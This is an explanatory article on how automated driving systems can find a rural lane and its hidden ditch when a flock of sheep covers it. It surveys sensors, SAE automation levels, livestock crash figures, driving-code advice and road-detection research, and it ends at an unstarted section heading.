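# How an automated driver should handle a road hidden by livestock or other unexpected obstacles

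## What does a road hidden by animals ask of an automated driver?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged, without a human watching the road. It relies on what its sensors detect (lane lines, kerbs, the edge of the tarmac, other vehicles, people) and usually on a stored map as well. Floodwater, smoke, snow and roadworks can hide or remove many of the visual cues. Herds of farm animals, which herders in many countries still walk along public roads, can hide them too, and they also block the road.

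Suppose a country lane is 3.5 m wide and has no painted lines. A ditch 1 m wide runs along each side, hidden by grass, so the verge looks level from the driver's seat. A vehicle comes round a bend at 60 km/h, about 17 m per second. Sixty sheep fill the lane ahead from edge to edge, with one herder on foot. If each sheep takes up about a square metre, the flock covers about 17 m of the lane. A car 1.9 m wide, centred on the tarmac, has 0.8 m between it and the ditch on either side.

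When animals hide the road, an automated driver has to solve several separate problems. It must locate the road and identify what is standing on it. A good map can give the exact position of the lane but doesn't show the sheep. Even a vehicle that detects every sheep may steer around them into a ditch if it doesn't know where the road is. The vehicle must also judge whether its view is good enough to rely on, since software can produce a confident answer from a poor picture. It then has to decide how early and how hard to brake, and how far from the animals to stop. Once stopped, it needs a next move, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing, taking another road, or getting advice from a remote human.

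Drivable space is the surface that the vehicle can physically and lawfully drive on, whether or not something is standing on it. Free space is the part of the drivable space that is currently empty. Unknown space is whatever the sensors cannot see, so it has not been confirmed as free or occupied. On an ordinary street, a designer can treat ground that looks empty as road, because it nearly always is. In the lane, however, the sheep occupy the drivable tarmac, and software that headed for the emptiest-looking ground would steer onto the grass over the ditch, which would not support a wheel.

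### From sensors to steering

Automated vehicles mostly rely on cameras, lidar and radar, and each measures something different.

A camera records brightness and colour, which makes it the sensor for recognising road signs, brake lights and a herder's orange vest. A single image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer depth from perspective, the usual size of objects, or a second camera.

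Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long they take to return. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 m, so the surface that reflected it is 30 m away. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because lidar supplies its own light, it is generally better than cameras at detecting obstacles after dark, according to *Koppla husdjuren* ("Leash your pets"), from the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS.

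Radar does the same with radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the change in the echo's frequency. It works well in fog and dust, but it shows shapes only coarsely, and an animal returns a much weaker echo than a car. Radar also measures nearly the same speed for a flock moving at walking pace as for the hedge beside it.

None of these sensors gives a usable view of the ground through a sheep. When one object hides another from a sensor, this is called occlusion. If a sensor at height *h* looks over an animal of height *s* at distance *d*, the strip of ground hidden behind the animal has length *d* × *s* / (*h* − *s*). For a roof sensor at 2 m and a sheep 0.8 m tall at 30 m, the hidden strip is 20 m long. This is longer than the flock, so the front row alone is enough to hide all the road beneath the others, even though the sensor can still detect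 their backs. At 10 m the strip is under 7 m long, so some ground comes back into view as the vehicle gets closer, provided there are gaps between the sheep.

Perception software then turns the measurements into objects and surfaces, such as a sheep, a person or the road. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts that choice into steering and braking. Some developers train one large network to do most of this, but the network must still do the same jobs internally.

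Errors in perception carry over into prediction and planning. If perception merges sixty sheep into one object, prediction will give that object one speed and one direction, although the flock can split and pass the vehicle on both sides. If perception labels the full width of the lane as "not road" because no tarmac is visible, planning will find no path and the vehicle will stop. Stopping is probably right, but the vehicle has stopped for a bad reason, and the error may still matter when a gap opens and the software has to work out where the lane was.

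### Who has to act

Whether an automated system has to do any of this depends on what type of system it is. The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from the engineering association SAE International. Its definition of the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures, but excludes choosing destinations and waypoints. Braking for the sheep is therefore part of the task, but turning back to take a route through another village arguably is not, and someone has to build that ability separately.

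SAE sorts driving automation systems into levels by which tasks the system performs and which a human performs. In the table, fallback means what the ADS or a human does when normal driving cannot safely continue. A takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", is a signal for a person in the driver's seat to resume driving.

| System | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback |
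|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2) | The human driver, all the time | The human driver, at once |
| ADS, Level 3 | The ADS | A person who stays ready to drive, after a takeover request |
| ADS, Level 4 | The ADS, within set conditions | The ADS |
| ADS, Level 5 | The ADS, wherever a human could drive | The ADS |

Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains the driver. Transport Canada's *Active driving assistance* states that a car that keeps its lane and its distance "is not an automated driving system". If such a car comes round the bend, the human has to notice the sheep and the ditch, regardless of what the software detects.

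At Level 3, the ADS must keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. At 60 km/h, the vehicle travels 83 m in five seconds, and a flock around a bend may come into view at a much shorter distance, so the ADS must brake for the sheep itself. SAE counts crash avoidance among the functions of an ADS.

The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the makers designed the system. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a Level 3 highway system needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the system uses a digital map, a combination of sensors or the vehicle ahead to keep going. When they later disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over. A temporary change of this kind does not automatically put the vehicle outside its domain,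 but the ADS has to determine when the change has become serious enough for a fallback. The lane with the sheep is harder than SAE's highway because there is no vehicle ahead to follow and because the lane never had lines, so a system that needs them should not have been driving there at all.

Fallback often ends in what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and treats the term as ambiguous. One ambiguity is that two stops at a flock of sheep can look the same to a driver behind, though only one is a minimal risk condition. SAE counts responses to objects and events as normal operation, so an ADS that stops for the sheep and expects to drive on in five minutes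 has not entered a minimal risk condition. It has entered one if it stops in the same spot because it can no longer tell where the road is.

Where the vehicle stops also matters. In several of SAE's examples, the vehicle leaves the traffic and parks on the shoulder, and SAE notes that some Level 3 systems can stop by themselves only where there is an empty shoulder. The lane has no shoulder, so a vehicle that tried to pull off the road would end up in the ditch. It would have to stop in its own path, just beyond a bend.

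SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced the 2021 edition in September 2026 and has simpler one-line descriptions of the levels. According to its scope statement, it is not a safety standard and gives no guidance on how a system should drive, so the levels determine only who must deal with sheep on the road.

### Where these systems drive

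At the end of 2026, most driverless vehicles are taxis, and they mostly work in cities. Dagens PS puts the fleet of Waymo, the American market leader, at several thousand. Europe has very few driverless vehicles. Uber and the British developer Wayve began a cautious taxi service in London in the summer, and Waymo has announced test drives in Munich. In the United States, the road safety regulator plans to let the robotaxi company Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into service for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

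These fleets do meet animals, but one at a time. Dagens PS reports that a Waymo taxi ran over and killed a cat called KitKat in the autumn of 2025, and that a dog in San Francisco ended up under another Waymo taxi soon afterwards. Waymo said the animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles. In the lane, by contrast, the animals are slow and numerous, and the difficulty is that they hide the road. A fleet's record with darting pets, good or bad, would therefore reveal little about how it would handle a flock.

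Owners, by contrast, use driver assistance wherever they drive. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites government figures showing that systems that both steer and control speed have reached 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles in China. A handful of EU countries, including the Netherlands, Denmark and Belgium, have approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name needs a human to watch the road. Critics in Denmark and Belgium complain that the cars keep to speed limits poorly and sometimes turn into roads that are closed to them. Some makers still begin in cities. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to its address-to-address assistance in selected California cities in December. A car that meets sixty sheep this winter will most likely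 have a human driver, perhaps with assistance switched on, and that driver will be fully responsible.

### How often vehicles hit livestock

Collisions with animals are common enough that several governments count them. NZTA's *Road-related animal deaths 2014-2024*, a table from New Zealand's transport agency, lists 3,629 crashes that involved animals between 2014 and September 2024. Fifteen killed someone and 115 more caused serious injury. Nobody was hurt in about four out of five crashes. The table covers all kinds of animals, so the share involving livestock is unknown.

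British figures are older or more local, but some are specific to farm animals. Hansard (1966) records a minister's answer that sheep and cattle were involved in 887 road accidents in Glamorgan and 413 in Monmouthshire, both in Wales, in 1965. In the New Forest, in southern England, local commoners' animals graze without fences. Verderers of the New Forest's *Road Traffic Accidents* (2025) reports that vehicles killed 289 of the 4,658 animals there in 1963, or 6.2 per cent. The toll is far lower now. Dorset View (2026) reports 108 incidents with ponies, cattle and donkeys in 2025, up from 97 the year before, and 47 animals killed, up from 37. Most of the accidents happened at night. Few people die in such crashes. Road Safety GB's *Sharp rise in fatal road incidents involving animals* (2012) gives transport department figures of eight deaths in 2011, one in 2010 and six in 2009 in collisions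 thought to have involved deer or sheep.

It is hard to tell how much of this applies to the lane. The contents of *Accident rate involving animals 2022*, from Spain's traffic authority (DGT), list sheep, goats and cattle separately, but whether the animals are loose in the dark or herded in daylight matters more than their species. The New Forest animals are loose, and many of the collisions happen in the dark. A flock with a herder in daylight is slower and easier to see, and it fills the whole road. None of the British or New Zealand counts separates the two situations, so they show that vehicles regularly hit livestock, but not how often anyone drives into a herded flock.

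### What a careful human driver does

A good human driver is a natural benchmark for an automated one, and at least one government has written that into law. Global Times reports that under the standard China released in August 2026, which takes effect in July 2027, a Level 3 or Level 4 system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Official codes and advice give a fair idea of what such a human does when there are animals on the road.

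Britain's Highway Code covers animals on the road in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*. Under Rule 214, a driver should pass animals slowly, leave plenty of room and be ready to stop. The driver should also keep the speed down at bends and on narrow country roads, and should not frighten animals by sounding the horn or revving the engine. If a herd blocks the road, the driver should stop and switch off the engine until the animals have left. An electric vehicle has no engine to switch off, so it presumably satisfies the rule by standing still and keeping quiet. Under Rule 206, drivers on narrow rural roads without a footway should slow down for people on foot, including the herder, and give them plenty of room.

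All this assumes that the driver can stop in time. *Vulnerable road users*, advice from Carmarthenshire County Council in rural Wales, tells drivers to slow down before a bend and make sure they can stop "within the distance you can see to be clear". Whether a car can do that at 60 km/h depends on the bend and the brakes. The same advice warns of mud on the road, which increases the stopping distance.

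New Zealand and Irish advice puts more weight on the herder. Drivers should follow any instructions the farmer gives and slow right down or stop until the animals have gone by, according to *What does this sign mean?* on DrivingTests.co.nz, a private site for learners. In Ireland, a driver must stop when a person in charge of animals signals for it, according to AA Ireland's *Animals on the road* (2021), which refers to the official Rules of the Road. This is demanding for an ADS, which has to find one person among sixty sheep, recognise that this person is in charge, and interpret a raised hand or a wave of a stick.

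The advice also conflicts in places. AA Ireland recommends using the horn to move a stray animal, which the Highway Code would discourage. For a cow or sheep on the road in the dark, DrivingTests.co.nz suggests turning off the headlights and edging forward, but warns that other drivers may then not see the car. It also mentions pulling over while a herd passes, which is sensible on a wide verge but not beside a hidden ditch. Distinguishing a stray, which someone may need to move, from a flock that already has a herder resolves much of the conflict. An ADS would need to make this distinction too, and to identify which country it is in.

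Herders have duties that produce warnings a vehicle could use. Rule 58 of the Highway Code, which Resolvo's *Rule 58* reproduces, recommends sending a second person ahead to alert traffic, especially at a bend. On winding roads in New Zealand, a pilot vehicle with flashing amber lights gives this warning. According to the Road Safety Authority's *Transportation and use of animals on roads*, anyone in charge of animals at night in Ireland should wear a reflective vest and carry a lamp that shows white to the front and red to the back. The lane has only one herder, who cannot walk with the flock and also stand beyond the bend, so the vehicle gets no warning before the sheep come into view.

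The codes give no guidance on finding the tarmac when sheep cover it, probably because people manage this without instruction. Drivers look at the hedges, which usually run parallel to the road, and at fence posts, which are set back from it and show the next curve above the animals' backs. Wheel tracks in mud or dust lead up to the flock and continue beyond it. The herder knows the lane and tends to walk where the footing is sound. A sheep that steps into the ditch suddenly stands lower than its neighbours. A local driver also remembers the lane, including the ditch, from when it was clear. Each of these cues can mislead. A hedge may be 1 m from the tarmac in one place and 3 m in another, and a visitor has no memory of the lane.

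## How can the vehicle find the road when its edges are hidden?

Software can use versions of all the cues that guide a human driver past a flock. But most road-finding software works by recognising the road surface, and these methods fail in different ways when sheep cover it.

### Lane lines and roadside posts

Lane-marking detection is the oldest method. Classical versions look for edges in the camera image and fit a line or gentle curve through them. The example lane has no markings, and on a marked road a flock hides both the paint and the tarmac.

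Snow is the best-measured comparison, because it can hide every line while leaving posts and trees visible. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, simulated 80,000 frames of German rural road, a quarter in summer and the rest under three depths of snow. They trained three lane detectors on the summer frames only. Two of these placed 92 per cent of the line points within five pixels of the truth in summer, but only 4 per cent in deep snow. Adding snowy frames to the training brought them back to between 74 and 85 per cent.

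After training only on summer scenes, the third detector still scored 62 per cent in deep snow, and 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of lane safety. Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute this to the simulated roads, which all have two lanes of one standard width. The detector could learn that layout and reproduce it with no lane line visible. On a road with a single lane 3.5 m wide, it could place a second lane over the ditch, so the safety score is not evidence that the detector is safe on roads with a different layout.

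Their own method uses the white posts beside German rural roads instead of the lines. The posts are 1 m tall, stand 0.5 m outside the line and are about 30 m apart. Software detects them, fits a smooth curve through those on each side, and shifts both curves inwards by 0.5 m. If the left and right posts are *d* metres apart, the road has (*d* − 1) / 3.5 lanes, so a gap of 8 m means two lanes. The better of two lidar detectors, again trained only on summer scenes, gave a three-dimensional accuracy of 74 per cent in deep snow, because snow doesn't change the shape of a post much. Two camera detectors found no posts, because the posts were white against a white background. The software could extend the curve 10 m past the last visible post before the errors became serious.

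Posts would work fairly well with a flock. The top 20 cm of a 1 m post shows above a sheep 0.8 m tall, and a flock 17 m long fits between one post and the next, so the software could often interpolate across it. The example lane has no such posts, though. It may have a hedge or a fence, but the method depends on a standard distance from post to road. A hedge's distance from the road varies, so the vehicle would need to have measured it beforehand.

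### What a segmentation network means by "drivable"

Segmentation can identify a road without lines. A neural network assigns every pixel of the camera image to a class, such as road, grass or sky, and the planning software treats the road pixels as places where the vehicle might drive. Researchers usually score the result by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the network and the reference label mark as road, divided by the area that either marks as road. If a network drew the example lane at the right width but 14 cm too far to one side, the IoU would be 92 per cent. An IoU of 63 per cent would mean a sideways error of 0.8 m, which would put a wheel at the edge of the ditch.

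Whether a trained network can find a hidden road depends largely on what its training labels mean. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) collected 100,000 short videos from drivers in the United States and had people label one frame from each. The labels divide the drivable area into the part where the car already has priority ("directly" drivable) and lanes it could move into ("alternatively" drivable). On highways and city streets, neither part overlaps the vehicles or objects on the road, so the labels mark only free space. By that definition, a network trained on them would be correct if it marked the tarmac as far as the first sheep and nothing beyond it, and its output would look much the same if the lane ended there.

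Yu and colleagues trained a network on 70,000 images, and it reached an IoU of 79.4 per cent for the directly drivable area and 63.3 per cent for the alternative drivable area. It did much better at simply segmenting the road. They suggested that finding the drivable area may need techniques beyond segmentation, because two lanes can look identical when only one is the car's own. The network did extend the drivable area over road without markings, which is more encouraging for an unmarked lane.

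In *Where can I drive?*, Michalke, Feng and colleagues (2020) at Bosch trained a small network, with 0.66 million parameters, to mark only the corridor of the car's own lane. They used about 5,000 labelled frames, recorded when their test car's ordinary lane detector had stopped working in bad conditions. The network scored an IoU of 97.6 per cent on about 500 further frames.

They also compared the network with classical line detection in 17 half-minute sequences. In heavy rain, the network supplied a usable corridor in 81 per cent of frames, against 21 per cent for the classical method. With faded lines, the figures were 75 and 44 per cent. In direct sunlight, which the training data did not include, the network did worse than the classical method, at 72 against 82 per cent. A corridor counted as usable if it was between 2 m and 6 m wide and long enough for 0.7 seconds of driving, which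 is 12 m at 60 km/h, so one that ran along the ditch could have passed.

The Bosch corridor is designed to end at the vehicle ahead. The network wasn't trained to treat sheep the same way, but if it did, the corridor would end at the nearest row of sheep. That would be useful for braking, but it would not show where the lane goes under the flock.

An even older approach needs no labels and looks for flat ground. In *Detecting Drivable Area for Self-driving Cars*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2017) combined lidar with a camera and classed a point as an obstacle if the surface around it tilted too far from level. Their software then drew rays from the car until each met an obstacle. The method needed no training and was competitive with established methods on KITTI, a widely used set of driving scenes, but it wrongly marked more ground as road. On city streets with marked lanes, its false positive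 rate was 10.4 per cent, against 3.9 to 5.2 per cent for three competing methods.

Liu and colleagues' software counts lawns and other flat areas as drivable, and they argued that a car might need such places in an emergency. That is reasonable beside a park, but in the example lane the longest rays would run straight across the ditch.

Recent work addresses roads without kerbs or lines. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) covers unpaved tracks that have the same colour and texture as the ground next to them, so any method that relies on appearance alone fails. In *OT-Drive* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues combine the camera image with the direction each patch of ground faces. They also describe each scene by its weather, time of day and type of road, so the network can handle combinations that were missing from its training.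 Averaged over drivable and undrivable ground, the intersection over union (IoU) was 95.16 per cent on unseen combinations and 89.79 per cent when they trained the network on one off-road dataset and tested it on another.

These are high scores for rough ground, but the test of unseen combinations had only about 700 images from two scenes. Its out-of-distribution inputs, meaning scenes or objects unlike those in the training data, were new mixtures of familiar conditions, which is a different kind of novelty from sixty animals on a track. The network was also slow, handling 3.73 frames per second, so a vehicle at 60 km/h would travel about 4.5 m between results. Zhao and colleagues note that a false detection could steer a vehicle into places such as ditches.

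### How much of a ditch lidar can measure

Lidar measures shape, so it can find raised road edges fairly easily. *Annotation-Free Detection of Drivable Areas and Curbs Leveraging LiDAR Point Cloud Maps* (Ma, Peng and Ma, 2026) detects kerbs by looking for neighbouring ground points whose heights differ by about the height of a kerb, and for breaks in the smoothness of the surface. It uses only the nearest 30 m of each scan, because further out the points are sparser and objects hide more of the ground.

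The edge of the example lane is a drop, which is much harder to detect. Suppose a sensor at height *h* faces a ditch of width *w* that crosses its line of sight at distance *R*. The near edge lies about *h*/*R* radians below the horizontal and the far edge about *h*/(*R* + *w*). The difference between them is the angle that the gap fills:

angle ≈ *hw* / (*R*(*R* + *w*))

Seen from a sensor 1.8 m above the ground, a ditch 1 m wide spans a vertical angle of 0.25 degrees at 20 m and 0.06 degrees at 40 m. Doubling the distance cuts the angle to about a quarter. A sheep at 40 m spans over 1 degree, about 18 times as much as the ditch.

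These angles can be compared with the spacing of real lidar beams. *Ithaca365* (Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a research car with one 128-beam lidar that covers 22.5 degrees and two 16-beam lidars that each cover 30 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 0.18 degrees apart in the first lidar and 2 degrees apart in the other two.

| Target | Vertical angle | Average beams, 128-beam lidar | Average beams, 16-beam lidar |
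|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch across the line of sight, 20 m | 0.25° | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Ditch across the line of sight, 40 m | 0.06° | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Ditch alongside a straight lane, 20 m | 1.9° | 11 | 0.9 |
| Sheep 0.8 m tall, 40 m | 1.1° | 6.5 | 0.6 |

An average of 0.4 means that a beam enters the ditch in roughly two scans out of five. Even then, the vehicle can't tell from 20 m how deep the ditch is, because a beam that just clears the near edge drops only *hw*/*R*, or 9 cm, before it meets the far wall. A dip 10 cm deep therefore gives the same returns at that distance as a metre-deep trench that would break a wheel.

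A ditch is easier to measure beside a straight lane than at a bend, because the line of sight crosses it at a slant rather than straight across. From the middle of the tarmac, a line that passes over the ditch's near edge 20 m ahead reaches the far edge at 31 m, so the angle in the table is much larger. Grass removes most of this advantage. If it fills the ditch to the height of the verge, many lidar pulses return from the blades and the ground appears level, however many beams the sensor has. Sheep on the verge also block the view.

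Developers of off-road vehicles describe the same gap in their software. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports on adapting the Autoware driving software to building sites. One set of thresholds for separating ground from obstacles misclassified uneven ground as obstacles, while another misclassified small rocks as ground. The paper concludes that sorting points into ground and obstacles is not enough, since a vehicle must also detect holes, trenches and drops. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) leaves such drops to future work because of the "absence of information" about them.

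That navigation software also cannot distinguish high grass from trees or rocks, so it takes needless detours. Its developers plan to make it class high grass as traversable, which would be an improvement in a field. In the example lane, however, treating grass as solid will keep the vehicle's wheels out of the ditch, and the improved version would need another way to avoid it.

### A map made when the lane was clear

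A stored map can show where the road's edges are when the sensors can't detect them. An earlier vehicle may have recorded the lane when there were no sheep on it, perhaps in winter when the grass was short enough to expose the ditch. To use the map, the automated vehicle has to work out its own position on it, to within a few centimetres if possible.

It can do this by matching its live lidar scan to the map. If *p* is a point in the scan and *q* the corresponding point in the map, the software searches for the rotation *A* and the shift *t* that make the following sum as small as possible:

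Σ *ω* ‖(*Ap* + *t*) − *q*‖²

The weight *ω* sets how much each pair of points counts. Once the software has found *A* and *t*, it can read the road's edges from the map and place them in the current scene. Ma and colleagues use this procedure and claim centimetre-level precision.

Sheep add hundreds of points that are not on the map. The software can give these points a low weight because they fit badly, and rely on what is visible above the sheep, such as hedges, trees and gateposts. Parallel hedges fix the vehicle's sideways position well, but they leave its position along the lane uncertain because one stretch of hedge resembles the next. Near a bend, an error along the lane makes the software place the turn too early or too late.

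Small errors can use up the 0.8 m between the car and the ditch. If the vehicle's heading estimate is wrong by 1 degree, it will place the lane edge 30 m ahead 0.52 m too far to one side. A position error of 0.3 m in the same direction brings the total to 0.82 m. Heading errors shift the lane edge less at shorter distances, so the map is most trustworthy over the first few metres of the flock.

Critics of maps usually object that they go out of date, which is a serious problem on rural lanes. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) describes a dataset with farm and forest routes, largely on dirt or gravel. Its drivers recorded the farm route on two days a month apart, and the vegetation and roadside machinery changed so much in between that the dataset's creators consider localisation there a significant challenge. Michalke and colleagues point out that detailed maps don't exist everywhere and need regular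 checking. They therefore want the vehicle to find its lane from its own sensors first and use the map only at a late stage, as a separate source.

Much of this objection concerns landmarks, the scenery that a vehicle uses to locate itself. That scenery changed on the farm route, but a tarmac lane and its ditch usually stay in place for years. Satellite positioning with correction signals doesn't depend on these landmarks, although tall trees can block it. The vehicle can also check the map on the approach by comparing the mapped edge with the visible edge of the tarmac. If the two agree to within a few centimetres for the last 50 m, it is reasonable to trust the map for the 17 m under the sheep. If they disagree, the vehicle still has time to stop relying on the map.

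That check also preserves the independence that Michalke and colleagues want. Two sources can only confirm each other if neither was built from the other. But the check can't reveal a change hidden entirely beneath the flock, such as a verge that collapsed last week. With a good map, the vehicle can reasonably infer where the lane runs and line up with it while waiting, but it still needs to inspect the ground before driving over it.

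### Memory of the last few seconds

A vehicle without a map may still have detected part of the lane before the sheep walked onto it. Vehicles commonly store such observations in an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into cells, perhaps 20 cm across, and records the probability that each cell is occupied.

Suppose a cell's probability of occupation starts at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, because the vehicle has no evidence either way. A sensor reading that suggests the cell is free might give a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. If the readings are independent, the software multiplies the cell's current odds by the odds from each new reading. After three such readings, the odds are (3/7)³, or about 0.08 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.07.

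Now a sheep steps in front of the cell and hides it. The cell receives no further readings, so its value stays at 0.07 even if another sheep walks into it a moment later. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines occluded space as everything that lies in neither *O*, the part of the map that objects occupy, nor *V*, the part that the sensors can see. This space is unknown, but a grid that stores only one number per cell can show it as free because of an old reading.

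A simple remedy is to let each hidden cell's value drift back towards 0.5 as its last reading ages. The drift has to be fast, because a sheep can cross a 20 cm cell in well under a second. But the record that the cell is tarmac should not fade in the same way, because the road surface doesn't move. The grid therefore needs one layer for the surface, which can keep its contents for the whole encounter, and another for emptiness, which expires almost at once. Software that combined them would either lose the road as soon as the sheep covered it or treat the space between two sheep as empty because it was empty two seconds ago.

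Earlier readings can also slow the response when the view returns. If an "occupied" reading gives a probability of 0.7, the first three only cancel the three "free" readings and bring the cell back to 0.5. A lidar that scans ten times a second needs 0.3 seconds to take three readings, and a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 5 m in that time. Designers can reduce the lag by limiting how close a cell's probability can get to 0 or 1.

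The main weakness of short-term memory in the lane is that it may contain nothing useful. If the flock is already there when the vehicle comes round the bend, the vehicle has not measured the tarmac underneath. This gap stays the same only if the sheep stand still. If they walk towards the vehicle, they move onto tarmac it has already recorded, and after 17 m the whole flock is on recorded ground. If they walk away, they uncover new tarmac directly in front of the vehicle.

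Stopping also keeps the vehicle from adding error to its stored grid. While moving, it has to shift the grid by its estimate of how far it has travelled and turned, and errors in that estimate accumulate. An error of 1 per cent over 30 m displaces the remembered road by 0.3 m.

### Networks that fill in the hidden part

Some networks estimate the hidden layout directly. An occupancy network converts images from several cameras into a three-dimensional grid or an overhead plan of the scene, and assigns a class to every cell, including cells that no camera can see. It can classify the hidden cells because its training scenes contain many examples of what usually lies behind a car or round a corner.

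*M²-Occ* (2026) tests an extreme case by removing one or more camera views. Without the front camera, an ordinary network produced a fragmented scene with no road ahead. *M²-Occ* reconstructed the missing road, and the result closely matched the true layout. The method reconstructs large things such as roads and vehicles fairly well, but fine details such as distant pedestrians remain difficult. It is also slower, taking 0.77 seconds per result with one view missing, against 0.50 for the ordinary network. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h travels about 13 m in 0.77 seconds.

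"Hallucinates" is a fair word because the network fills in the road that would normally be there, given the rest of the scene. Most lanes continue much as they began, so the result will usually be right and useful for planning a gentle approach. But if the tarmac narrows beneath the flock, or the ditch cuts in towards a culvert, no image shows the change, and the network will draw an ordinary road with a clean edge. Whether it can also indicate how little evidence it has depends on measuring its uncertainty.

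*Footprints and Free Space from a Single Color Image* (Watson, Firman and colleagues, 2020) describes an older, more cautious network, trained to predict both visible and hidden walkable ground. Where an object hid the ground in one video frame, the researchers projected it in from neighbouring frames where it was visible. For pixels whose ground never appeared in any frame, the training pushed the network towards "not traversable", with a quarter of the weight given to known cases. The network would therefore treat an unseen strip of lane as blocked unless the surroundings gave strong evidence that it was traversable.

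Watson and colleagues also separate the question of where the ground would be if every object vanished from the question of which hidden ground is actually empty. Their network addresses the second by removing each object's footprint from the predicted ground. A vehicle in the lane needs both answers, because it must work out where the tarmac runs beneath the sheep and also avoid planning a path through them. However, the network would not protect the vehicle from the ditch, because it classifies anything a person could walk over, including grass, as traversable.

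The animals' movement may provide another clue. *Walking = Traversable?* (2023) describes a robot that cannot see much of an office floor because furniture is in the way. It tracks people and infers that there is open floor between any two stationary objects they pass between. A vehicle could likewise track sheep and record where they have walked. The inference is much weaker on a farm lane, since a sheep can cross soft grass or scramble through a ditch that would trap a wheel. The sheep's height would be more informative than their position, because if their backs drop by 30 cm along a line, that line is probably the edge of a ditch.

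### Learning from earlier drives

Training a network to find unmarked roads requires labelled data, and labelling by hand is slow. One alternative is to label the path of an earlier drive as road, because the wheels have already travelled over it. Alamikkotervo, Toikka and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-based Road Autolabeling with Lidar-Camera Fusion in Winter Conditions*, did this on suburban and country roads in Finland in February 2024. Their software labels the strip between the wheel tracks as road and extends the label sideways to similar ground. It uses the camera to score similarity in appearance, and lidar to score similarity in height and the absence of upward steps.

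They then trained a camera-only network on about 17,000 of these automatic labels. Its IoU was 90.7 per cent overall and 91.9 per cent on country roads. A network trained on only 200 hand-labelled images reached 89.7 per cent overall, and a conventional lidar method for finding road boundaries reached 70.0 per cent. The study predates the newest networks, but it is still one of the closer matches to the example lane because it used real country roads whose markings and edges are often indistinct.

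Its height score would fail at the ditch. A point *H* above the middle of the driven track scores exp(−*H*²/*σ*²), where *σ* is 0.1 m, so a snowbank 20 cm high scores about 0.02 and is clearly marked as roadside. But the software sets *H* to zero for any point below the track, which gives a score of 1, or definite road. The step score ignores downward steps, so it also stays at 1 until the ground rises at the far side. The combined label is the average of the lidar and camera scores, so inside the ditch it cannot fall below 0.5 before the final clean-up, even if the grass looks nothing like tarmac. Alamikkotervo and colleagues state that the method assumes a road lower than its surroundings and would need changes for off-road use. The assumption usually holds between Finnish snowbanks.

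When something blocks the camera's view of a wheel position, the software discards that part of the scan. This keeps the labels clean but leaves another gap, because the network gets no examples of road that continues behind an obstacle.

Ma and colleagues fill such gaps by merging many scans into one map and taking the labels from it. On KITTI, the map-based labels agreed with human ones at an IoU of 92.29 per cent, against 85.36 per cent for labels from single scans. Most of that gain presumably comes from ground that was hidden or too distant in any one scan. The method needs a detectable kerb, and a separate program discards samples in which kerb detection has failed, for example because of severe occlusion or weak shapes. A grassy lane full of sheep has both problems, so the program would probably discard samples from it.

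A vehicle behind a flock needs to find the whole road, including the parts the animals hide, and Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues come closest to labelling this. They drove the same 15 km route through town, campus and countryside 40 times over a year and a half, in sun, rain, snow and darkness. They outlined the road once on a lidar map from good weather, then projected the outline into images from the other drives, so the labels continue under snow and cars. They trained a network to predict this complete road and tested it at places left out of the training data.

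When the training and test weather matched, the IoU was between 93 and 96 per cent within 30 m and between 55 and 58 per cent beyond 30 m. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues separated the two ranges because most road pixels in an image belong to the first few metres in front of the car, where the task is easy, so a network can get a high overall score while getting the distant road wrong. The single scores of 90 per cent and more in other studies may have the same problem. If the error beyond 30 m were only a sideways shift on a road 3.5 m wide, an IoU of 58 per cent would mean a shift of 0.93 m, enough to put a wheel over the ditch. The real errors may have other shapes, but a vehicle that meets a flock at 40 m shouldn't rely on the network's outline of the road there until it is much closer.

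Even in this benchmark, the main obstacles are cars, and the road is often visible between and around them, whereas the flock covers the lane from edge to edge. The benchmark's object labels cover vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but no animals, and the researchers dropped places where the live scan did not align well with the map, which are probably some of the hardest. The human labels of Watson and colleagues also cover hidden ground, but for only 697 KITTI images. In the snow simulation, the labels follow the lane under the snow, but the software could rely on posts and standard widths. The off-road studies treat ditches as a hazard but do not report how often their methods detect them.

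The repeated-drive method could close most of this gap at modest cost. A team could record a lane when it was empty and the grass was short, survey the ditch, and return to record the lane again from behind a flock. The first drive would supply the labels for the second, including the tarmac hidden under the sheep. The team could then score each estimated road edge by its sideways error at 10, 20 and 40 m, and compare that error with the 0.8 m that the car has to spare.

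## How does the vehicle detect animals and objects it was not trained on?

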